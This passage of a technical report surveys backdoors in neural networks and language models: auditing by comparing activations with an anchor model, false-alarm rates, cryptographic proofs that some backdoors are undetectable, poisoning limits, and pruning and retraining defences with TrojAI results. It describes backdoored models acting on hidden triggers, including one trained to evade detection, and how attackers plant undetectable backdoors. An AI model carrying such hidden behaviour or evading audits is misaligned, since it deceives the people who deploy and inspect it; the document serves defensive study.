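The method trains the anchor to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Let h_l^S(x) be the list of numbers inside the suspect at layer l when it reaches the end of prompt x, and h_l^R(x) the same list for the anchor. Training minimises

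Σ_l ‖h_l^R(x) − h_l^S(x)‖²

averaged over the prompts. Since ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, the anchor learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and looks for those on which their activity still differs. One measure of the difference is

score(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^R(x), h_l^S(x)))

where cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

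One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, and the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average. An auditor could then have found the backdoor by asking more about Harry Potter. In another model, which responded to a deployment code word, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, even though they didn't trigger the behaviour.

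The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two suspect models answered dangerous requests only if the user added a secret ending, which the method could not find. Requests about bombs and cyberattacks rose to the top of the ranking. This suggested that someone had interfered with the models' refusals, but the anchor model had gone through separate safety training, and models trained separately often handle such requests differently.

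The researchers also chose a few of the 518 groups by hand because they were close to the triggers. A real auditor would need a large collection of prompts that happened to include something similar. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown. In a test with the Harry Potter model, training the suspect to escape detection made its backdoor unreliable, but one version still responded to 48% of triggers. Its Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so someone who read only the ten highest-scoring groups would have missed it.

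The result is a ranking of groups, and even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, so a person still has to investigate the top of the list and decide whether anything there is a planted behaviour.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

TrojAI's researchers use "natural Trojans" to mean weaknesses that a model picks up by accident during ordinary training, such as the link between cows and grass mentioned earlier. A search for triggers can find these shortcuts as well as planted ones.

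Slightly changed pictures, called adversarial examples, can also fool a network that has no backdoor. Some changes work on many pictures, which makes them very similar to the patterns that *Neural Cleanse* searches for. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team therefore tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that planted backdoors would be easier to tell apart from ordinary errors. The detector teams still had to build filters for false alarms. A model from an unknown uploader may not have been trained this carefully, so it could produce even more of them.

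A detector may also find a behaviour that the developer intended. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined an official Qwen2.5 model, a group of politically sensitive questions about China ranked first. The same group didn't stand out in a Llama model used for comparison. They conclude that the difference came from Qwen's later training, but say their method can't show whether anyone put it there deliberately.

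The cause of a weakness may matter less than its effect to someone deciding whether to run a model. Reese and colleagues report that some of the detection methods can also help developers find and repair natural Trojans, which arise without tampering. An auditor should therefore report a weakness and the input that exposes it, even without evidence that someone altered the model.

### Why most alarms would be false

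False alarms become a bigger problem when tampering is rarer than in the earlier example of 10 backdoored checkpoints among 1,010. Suppose a public site scans 100,000 checkpoints and 100 of them have edits of the kind that Zeng and colleagues studied. A detector that catches 91.4% of edited checkpoints finds about 91. With a false-positive rate of 9.7%, it also flags about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

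(r·t) / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

where r is the share of checkpoints that someone has tampered with, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Here it comes to 0.9%, or fewer than one alarm in a hundred.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one clean checkpoint in 1,100, for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector has a rate that low would require testing it on more than 3,000 clean checkpoints with no false alarms. The published tests are much smaller. With 3 false alarms in 31 clean checkpoints, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%.

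A site could run the quick detector first, then a slower audit on the checkpoints it flags. If GPT-6 Astra audited the 9,781 flagged checkpoints and performed as it did in the study, about 66 edited and 94 clean ones would remain flagged, so 41% of the alarms would be real. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which nobody has tested. Both may well flag the same unusual but clean models, since AI agents helped design the quick detector.

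The calculation is different for someone with one doubtful checkpoint. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of this kind of edit, perhaps because the uploader has given a false account of where the model came from. An alarm from the combined detector would raise that chance to about 51%. That would be reason enough to use another model if a suitable one is available, even though the checkpoint could easily be clean. A pass would lower the chance to about 1%, but only for the kind of edit that the detector had learned to recognise.

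## What inspection cannot promise

Future detectors will recognise more kinds of tampering, but cryptographers have proved that, for some models, no efficient test can tell a backdoored copy from a clean one. These proofs mostly cover models unlike the ones people download, and some rely on an unusual definition of a clean model.

### The guessing game

The proofs define undetectability through a game. A challenger flips a fair coin and, depending on the result, gives an inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one. The inspector knows the procedures that produce both kinds of model, but not the attacker's secrets. The inspector runs a test on the model, and the test has to answer "clean" or "backdoored". Its distinguishing advantage is

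Adv = |2 · Pr[correct answer] − 1|

A test that answers at random is correct half the time and has an advantage of 0. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and so does a test that is always wrong, because the inspector could reverse its answers.

The advantage can also be calculated from a detector's usual error rates. If it flags a share t of backdoored models and a share f of clean ones, the chance of a correct answer is ½t + ½(1 − f), so

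Adv = |t − f|

The combined detector for the Microsoft edits flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones, an advantage of 0.82. A detector that flags 60% of both has an advantage of 0, so its alarms give the recipient no information about whether a checkpoint was edited.

The definition considers only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage:

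|Pr[test flags a clean model] − Pr[test flags a backdoored model]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The right-hand side means that, as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this form.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability separately for different levels of access. An inspector with query access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while one with white-box access also has the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an inspector who has the weights can still run every query test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. Only a white-box theorem limits what the recipient of a checkpoint could find by reading the weights.

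Measuring accuracy on labelled examples is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't cause a lasting, measurable loss of accuracy compared with the clean models in the detection game.

### Any classifier, if the inspector can only ask questions

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn which small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, will guarantee approval. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

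Their theorem for query access shows that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can give a classifier from any training procedure a backdoor that no efficient query test can detect. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to take far too long. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but digital signatures, which the theorem uses, depend on them.

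Without the attacker's key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, even by reading the weights. Trigger inversion would therefore fail on such a model. Seeing examples of triggered inputs wouldn't help an observer make new ones.

An inspector with white-box access might still notice the addition to the network, because this construction is not designed to hide it. Detecting tampering is therefore a separate problem from finding the trigger. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar backdoor in language models that no efficient search can activate, even with access to the weights, but that is not fully undetectable under white-box inspection.

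### White-box proofs for unusual networks

The main white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the output weights wᵢ. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model trained this way that no efficient test can detect, even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers base many codes meant to withstand quantum computers on the same assumption.

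The attacker in this theorem runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could check every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or require proof that the trainer drew them honestly.

They also proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, using an assumption about a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Unlike with the query-access backdoor, anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn to trigger the white-box backdoors on other inputs.

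Both white-box proofs need a hidden layer that stays random, but developers usually train every layer, so neither result applies directly to a typical checkpoint. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

The results also affect attempts to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can alter its answer. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. No efficient test could tell a backdoored classifier from a robust one, yet a small change to any input could flip the backdoored classifier's answer. No efficient inspection of a finished classifier could then certify that it is robust.

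*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers a statistical form of white-box undetectability, in which the distributions of clean and backdoored models are so similar that even an inspector with unlimited computing time could hardly tell the models apart.

### Networks inside obfuscated programs

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The proof requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form in which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are similar in size and always give the same outputs.

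If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by also assuming that there is a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

The clean models in this game are obfuscated too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that an honest company might obfuscate a network to protect its methods or private training data. But they describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and in 2026 indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical for real networks. The theorem does not apply to a checkpoint that the recipient can read as an ordinary series of layers. If a supplier did deliver an obfuscated network, the theorem would be a good reason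 not to rely on inspecting it.

### Noise with a hidden direction

Sparse PCA detection, the problem behind the theorem on random ReLU networks, also underlies a newer result about trained image classifiers. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. In the detection problem, an inspector receives t samples, each a list of d numbers, and must decide which of two sources produced them:

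N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The source on the left is noise in which every number varies independently with variance 1. The source on the right is the same except along one unknown direction v, where the variance is 1 + θ. This direction is sparse, meaning it uses only k of the d coordinates. For example, if d is 3 and v is (0.71, 0.71, 0), the first two numbers in each sample vary slightly more than the third and tend to rise and fall together.

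The set of coordinates that v uses is called its support. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the number of possible supports is

10,000! / (100! · 9,900!) ≈ 6.5 × 10^241

No computer could try them all, but this doesn't show that the problem is hard. There are just as many ways to choose 100 numbers from a list of 10,000, and a computer can find the 100 largest almost instantly by sorting the list.

Sparse PCA is also easy when the signal is strong, even though the number of possible supports is the same as when it is weak. Suppose the inspector has 1,000 samples and v uses its 100 coordinates equally, so each of those coordinates has a variance of 1 + θ/100. If θ is 100, their variance is 2, while the measured variance of an ordinary coordinate is typically within about 0.045 of 1. The inspector only has to calculate 10,000 variances and pick out the large ones. If θ is 1, the variance is 1.01,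 and the difference from 1 is smaller than the typical measurement error.

The hardness assumption therefore includes the strength of the signal and the number of samples. It applies when k is no larger than about √d and θ becomes vanishingly small compared with

k · √(log d / t)

as d grows. Under those conditions, the assumption is that every efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero. In the example, the expression is about 9.6, so a θ of 100 is roughly ten times too strong and a θ of 1 is roughly ten times weaker than the threshold.

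Support for the assumption comes from another problem, called planted clique. In a large group of n people, each pair is equally likely to be acquainted or not, except that someone has hidden a smaller group whose members all know one another. Most researchers believe that no efficient method can detect the hidden group if it has fewer than about √n members. Mathematicians have shown that an efficient solution to the hard cases of sparse PCA would also solve hard cases of planted clique. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that either problem is hard.

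### A theorem about trained classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, used sparse PCA to bring white-box undetectability much closer to the models that people download. They started with normally trained image classifiers and changed weights only in the final, fully connected layers. They proved that telling the backdoored classifier from a specially defined clean reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, even for an inspector who can read all the weights and knows the general method of attack. The theorem requires the planted signal to stay within the range where sparse PCA detection is assumed to be hard.

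Its guarantee is weaker than the one from Goldwasser and colleagues. The advantage must shrink towards zero as the layers get wider, but it may do so very slowly. For example, the guarantee would allow an advantage of 1/log d, which is 0.16 for a layer with 512 inputs and still 0.07 for one with a million. Choudhary and colleagues point out that known algorithms for sparse PCA, although too slow to count as efficient, already rule out a negligible advantage.

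The backdoor was tested on small colour images with a simple convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives averages over ten runs. The first three percentage columns show accuracy on ordinary images.

| Images | Classifier | Original | Clean reference | Backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
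| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | ViT | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
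| Traffic signs | ViT | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The trigger was not equally reliable on all tasks. On traffic signs, its success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points across runs. Some triggers also worked on classifiers without the backdoor. The original ConvNet for house numbers gave the planted answer on 28.6% of triggered images, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 75.5% success rate.

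### Three detectors close to guessing

Choudhary and colleagues then ran *Neural Cleanse* and two other detectors that search for triggers, FeatureRE and UNICORN. Each detector examined ten backdoored and ten clean reference models for each of the nine combinations of classifier and images. The mean advantages were 0.14 for *Neural Cleanse*, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 overall. In most settings, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none.

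The average of 0.12 may even overstate the detectors' performance. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a detector gets a positive score even if it flags more clean models than backdoored ones, as happened in several cases. If those cases count as negative, the overall average falls to about 0.05. Small samples also produce differences by chance. A detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16 between two groups of ten models.

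UNICORN did better in two cases. It flagged nine of ten backdoored ResNet-18 models for house numbers, but also four of ten clean ones. Among the ViT models for traffic signs, it flagged five of ten backdoored ones and no clean ones. Both results give an advantage of 0.50, but ten models per group are too few to show whether they would replicate.

In these tests, the three detectors were of little use against this backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues did not test detectors that analyse the weights or AI models that audit a checkpoint directly, so their results provide no evidence about either.

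### An accuracy drop that the theorem should not allow

A simpler test, measuring accuracy, would have worked better on some of the same models. The backdoor reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the clean reference stayed at 86.8%. Across all nine combinations, the reference lost at most 0.2 points. With 1,000 labelled images, the standard error of an accuracy measurement is a little over one point, so an inspector could easily see a gap of 8.5 points.

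Accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points for the backdoored ResNet-18 and 0.6 for the reference. If the results were roughly normally distributed, an inspector who flagged every model with accuracy below 85% would flag about 94% of the backdoored models and fewer than 1% of the reference models. The inspector's advantage would be more than 0.9, compared with 0.30 for UNICORN, the best of the three detectors on these models.

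This shows that the guarantee did not yet hold for the ResNet-18 models in the experiments. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become very wide. The formal definition of the attack allows accuracy to fall by a small constant amount, but undetectability in the guessing game requires any measurable drop to disappear.

The strength of the planted signal helps explain the gap. The theorem applies only when θ is far below k · √(log d / t). For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the expression is about 17. The reported θ was at least 419 times k, or about 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the theorem because θ did not grow faster than k across the networks they tested. But if t stayed at 10 and θ at 419 times k, the expression would exceed θ only in a layer with more than 10^762,000 inputs. Unknown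 constants make such comparisons rough, but no real layer could be nearly that wide.

At this strength, someone with the original weights could distinguish the backdoored model from the reference by measuring how far the weights had moved. In units of the noise variance, the reference noise moves each group of 512 weights by a squared distance of about 512, and the backdoor adds about 9,200 on average. The proof is meant to hold even when the inspector knows the original weights, so this is another efficient test that distinguishes the two models at the sizes tested.

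A recipient may not be able to use either test. Without the original weights, they cannot do the subtraction, and if they don't know what accuracy to expect, they could mistake 78.3% for the result of mediocre training. The uploader could also advertise the lower figure. The recipient should therefore compare a classifier's accuracy with that of clean models of the same design and treat an unexplained shortfall as a warning. This comparison would reveal much less about the ViT, which lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on traffic signs.

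### What counts as clean

The reference model in the theorem is the developer's trained classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues added the noise because the proof needs a precise probability distribution of clean models to compare with the backdoored ones, and nobody can write down the distribution from which ordinary trained weights come.

The justification for calling these models clean is that the noise hardly changes their behaviour. A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. If the highest score leads by at least γ, and noise moves every score by less than γ/2, the answer stays the same. In the experiments, the original and the reference agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images. The strict condition held less often, for 76.6% to 87.8% of images with the ConvNet.

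Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must give the same result for two models that behave identically. A detector that passes the original must therefore also pass the reference, and by the theorem it then can't reliably flag the backdoored model. This argument is convincing if it is limited to detecting backdoors.

But the theorem doesn't rule out a test that recognises the added noise. Such a test might let a recipient flag both the reference and the backdoored model while passing ordinary checkpoints. Flagging the reference would be a false alarm, but such alarms might be rare because few honest publishers have a reason to add this noise. Nobody has shown that such a test would work without the original weights, and ordinary compression also disturbs weights, which could make the noise hard to recognise.

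The theorem also leaves the question of language models largely unsettled. The hardness argument depends only on how the weights change, so it could apply to other tasks, but a working attack also needs a trigger that produces a strong enough signal inside the network. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated such triggers only for image classification. They say it is unknown whether similar triggers exist for text or speech, where an attacker can't make the tiny adjustments that pixels allow.

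### When a defender can recognise the trigger

In the guessing game, the inspector must judge a model without seeing a triggered input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an easier task, in which the defender sees an input and must decide whether it is the trigger. They chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that judging the model alone can be impossible.

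Their game works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which gives yes-or-no answers, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

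The trigger must be random for the defense to work. If the attacker could choose it freely, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of success depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best chance is

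max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore does well when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, because a function from a limited class has to be peculiar to change its answer on so few inputs.

The defence relearns the function from samples. Suppose the backdoor affects one ordinary input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 inputs, labels them with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer for the input being checked. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an affected input, so the prediction usually reflects the clean function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

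This defence generally takes far too long, but it is efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some defences are faster still. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random input has only about a one-in-a-million chance of following a particular path of 20 questions. A rarely triggered backdoor therefore tends to need a long path. For random inputs made of zeros and ones, Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender can catch the trigger by checking the length of its path.

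If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Even with the trigger in front of them, the defender can do barely better than guess. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated example, though a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They also note that the defender could easily find the trigger with the secret key used to build the original function, so information about how a model was made can make an otherwise impossible inspection easy.

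These guarantees don't directly apply to a downloaded language model. Its VC dimension is probably enormous, and nobody has shown that an efficient algorithm can relearn such a model from its answers. A real attacker can also choose a convenient trigger, as Hong and colleagues did by adapting triggers to their image classifiers.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power than one who can write the function directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if this attacker plants a trigger rule that works well, a defender with enough examples could reconstruct it. The trigger rule determines which inputs set off the backdoor. It may be more complicated than a fixed phrase. For example, it may depend on a certain sentence structure or a combination of words.

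The argument is short. To plant a rule through poisoned data, the attacker gives a training program examples labelled according to that rule. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the program has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn it too. If the resulting model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs, its total error is at most

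ε₁ · Pr[trigger] + ε₀ · Pr[no trigger]

Poisoning can plant only rules that an efficient program can learn, so the defender can reconstruct any rule it plants. Keeping a key secret doesn't prevent this, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The backdoored models memorised many of their training examples, but on new inputs both they and the defender's models were only about 50% accurate, which is chance level.

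The same pattern appeared with three published attacks on text. For triggers based on sentence structure, the attacker reached 86% accuracy and the defender 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for statistical patterns in word choice. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not protect them once the defender had labelled examples.

Getting those examples is the hard part for a recipient, who usually has no triggered inputs. Kaneko also tried obtaining them by trigger inversion, for rules that required a set of phrases to appear together. When the rule used one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but three to eight phrases typically required about three times as many. With ten phrases, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The defender in these tests also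 knew the planted reply before starting trigger inversion.

The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting or removing a backdoor. It excludes attackers who edit weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues use direct edits or tampered randomness, so the two sets of theorems are compatible. The seven-neuron change to the agent model was also a direct edit. A recipient with only the finished checkpoint may not know whether a backdoor came from poisoned data or a direct edit, and so can't assume that Kaneko's guarantee applies.

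## Removing or containing a backdoor that cannot be found

A recipient who can't tell whether a checkpoint has a backdoor can still guard against one by changing the weights in ways that tend to destroy planted behaviour, or by limiting the damage the model could do if that behaviour appeared. Neither approach requires knowing the trigger, but changing the weights has worked much better on small image classifiers than on language models.

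### Fine-pruning

An early cleaning method combines pruning with a short period of retraining. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on a finding from *BadNets* that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay almost silent on ordinary ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average output.
2. Remove the least active neuron, then the next least active, and so on, measuring accuracy on clean inputs after each removal.
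3. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean data.

Pruning first removes neurons that neither ordinary nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, and attack success falls while accuracy holds steady. Eventually it removes neurons that ordinary inputs depend on, and accuracy drops. A defender without the trigger can't measure attack success, so they can't tell when the backdoor has stopped working and have to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

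Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, a speech recogniser misclassified spoken digits when a certain noise was added, and a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs carrying a Post-it note. The researchers pruned only the last convolutional layer, and the backdoors stopped working once they had removed 68% to 82% of that layer's neurons. When they stopped pruning at an accuracy loss of about 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

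Pruning alone can fail because a backdoor can use the same neurons that process ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues built networks with this overlap, and pruning could not remove the backdoor without harming performance on ordinary inputs.

Retraining alone can fail for the opposite reason. The basic training rule changes a weight w by

Δw = −η · a · g

where a is the output of the neuron that feeds into the weight, g measures how strongly the error depends on the sum that the weight contributes to, and η is the step size. If the neuron's output is 0 on every clean example, the change is 0 too. In the earlier example of an edited neuron, someone had raised a weight in the next layer from 0.1 to 10. On clean data that weight only ever multiplies zero, so retraining has no reason to lower it.

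When the two are combined, pruning removes the silent neurons and retraining alters the shared ones. In the best cases, attack success fell to 0% and accuracy dropped by only 0.4%. The combination worked less well on traffic signs, one of the three tasks, where attack success fell from 99% to 29% for the original backdoor and from 90% to 37% for the one built to withstand pruning.

These networks were small by current standards, and their backdoors came from poisoned training data. The seven neurons that Zeng and colleagues edited in an agent model would be natural to prune, because removing them hardly affects the model's ordinary predictions. But Zeng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show whether any particular pruning rule would remove the planted command. The image backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues relies on neurons that are often active on ordinary images, so a rule that removes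 the least active neurons could easily leave it in place.

### Sensitive neurons and deliberate forgetting

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) chooses which neurons to remove by their sensitivity to disturbance rather than their activity. The method disturbs a network's neurons in whatever way does the most harm, then removes the most sensitive ones. Under this disturbance, backdoored networks failed much more easily than clean ones and tended to give the planted answer even on clean inputs.

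This could work because the next layer multiplies the edited neuron's output by 10, so raising that output by 0.5 adds 5 to the score of the planted answer. The same increase in a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by 0.1 adds only 0.05. Disturbing the neurons partly imitates the trigger, so a defender can find the important ones without having the trigger.

Reese and colleagues describe a method from the TrojAI programme called selective amnesia, which first retrains the network on clean inputs with random labels. This destroys both its ability to do its proper task and its response to the trigger. The defender then restores the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. According to Reese and colleagues, this improved on the best existing defences on both image and text tasks. The method suits classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels to scramble and relearn.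 Restoring the general abilities of a large language model from a small set of examples would be much harder.

### What retraining on clean data achieves

Retraining on clean data is the simplest remedy, and many recipients already do it to adapt a model to their own work. Choudhary and colleagues tested it on the backdoor from their undetectability theorem. They retrained only the final layers, which contained the backdoor, on a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set (about 500 images for CIFAR-10, 730 for house numbers and 390 for traffic signs). The table shows how often each classifier gave the planted answer on triggered images, averaged over ten runs.

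| Images | Classifier | Original, without backdoor | Backdoored | After 20 rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 0.3% | 99.5% | Above 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.8% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 18.6% | 99.6% | Above 99% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 28.6% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers | ViT | 0.4% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
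| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 11.6% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 2.8% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 1.2% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor in two of the nine cases, but in five the backdoor still worked more than half the time. The network's design did not reliably predict the outcome. Retraining left the ConvNet's backdoor almost intact on CIFAR-10 but removed it on traffic signs. More clean data might have helped, but the test already favoured the defender, who knew which layers to retrain.

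Accuracy recovered quickly whether or not the backdoor survived, so a recipient could not have used accuracy alone to tell whether the backdoor was gone. After one round, the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original classifier's 80.2%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. The accuracy of the ResNet-18 for house numbers rose from 85.2% to 92.9%, and its backdoor eventually disappeared.

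Retraining can also destroy evidence. In some of the classifiers, this backdoor lowered accuracy enough that the loss could have revealed it, but one round of retraining restores most of that accuracy. The recipient should therefore measure a checkpoint's accuracy before trying to clean it. The vision transformers had lost little accuracy to begin with, and their backdoors were the hardest to remove, so neither measuring accuracy nor retraining offers much protection for that design.

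Backdoors in language models can survive retraining too, as the one in the edited GPT-2-XL did. Pruning and retraining can also activate dormant behaviour, so a cleaned checkpoint needs the same safety tests as any other new version.

### Scoring a repair

A method that deletes every weight would remove any backdoor, so a fair score has to count what the repair costs. TrojAI used a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the relative fall in attack success by the share of accuracy that the model keeps:

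fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

A is the attack success rate and C is the clean accuracy. Suppose a repair reduces attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 92% to 90%. The first factor is 76/95 = 0.80 and the second is 90/92 = 0.98, so the fidelity is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.78.

A repair that eliminated the backdoor but reduced accuracy from 92% to 72% would also score 0.78. One of these models still responds to about one trigger in five, while the other makes many more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Which is worse depends on what the model is for, and Reese and colleagues leave that judgement to the user.

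Fidelity reveals a failure that accuracy alone would hide. The retrained ConvNet on CIFAR-10 recovered its accuracy but would score less than 0.01 on fidelity, because its attack success barely fell. However, only someone who has the trigger can calculate fidelity, so a recipient can't use it to check whether their own checkpoint is clean. They can still use it to choose between cleaning methods that researchers have tested on known backdoors.

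The programme's image round covered traffic-sign classifiers, some without backdoors. It compared weight pruning with two methods that monitor the network's internal activity while it runs. One rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activity so that the network can still give the right answer.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
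|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Elsewhere in their report, Reese and colleagues give the correction method's fidelity as 0.94, but the method ranked first by a wide margin with either figure. It had learned from 288 example networks, half of them backdoored, and few recipients have a collection of backdoored networks similar to the one they want to clean. It also needed 300 reference images. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the attack success rate remaining after correction from 18% to 29%.

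In this round, pruning left the clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. This matters for anyone who plans to treat every downloaded checkpoint for backdoors as a precaution, because most of those checkpoints will be clean.

### Language models are harder to clean

TrojAI's results for language models were much worse. Reese and colleagues replaced accuracy in the fidelity formula with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The two best entries, both from December 2024, reached fidelities of 0.52 and 0.51. After the best entry repaired the models, the triggers still worked about 66% of the time.

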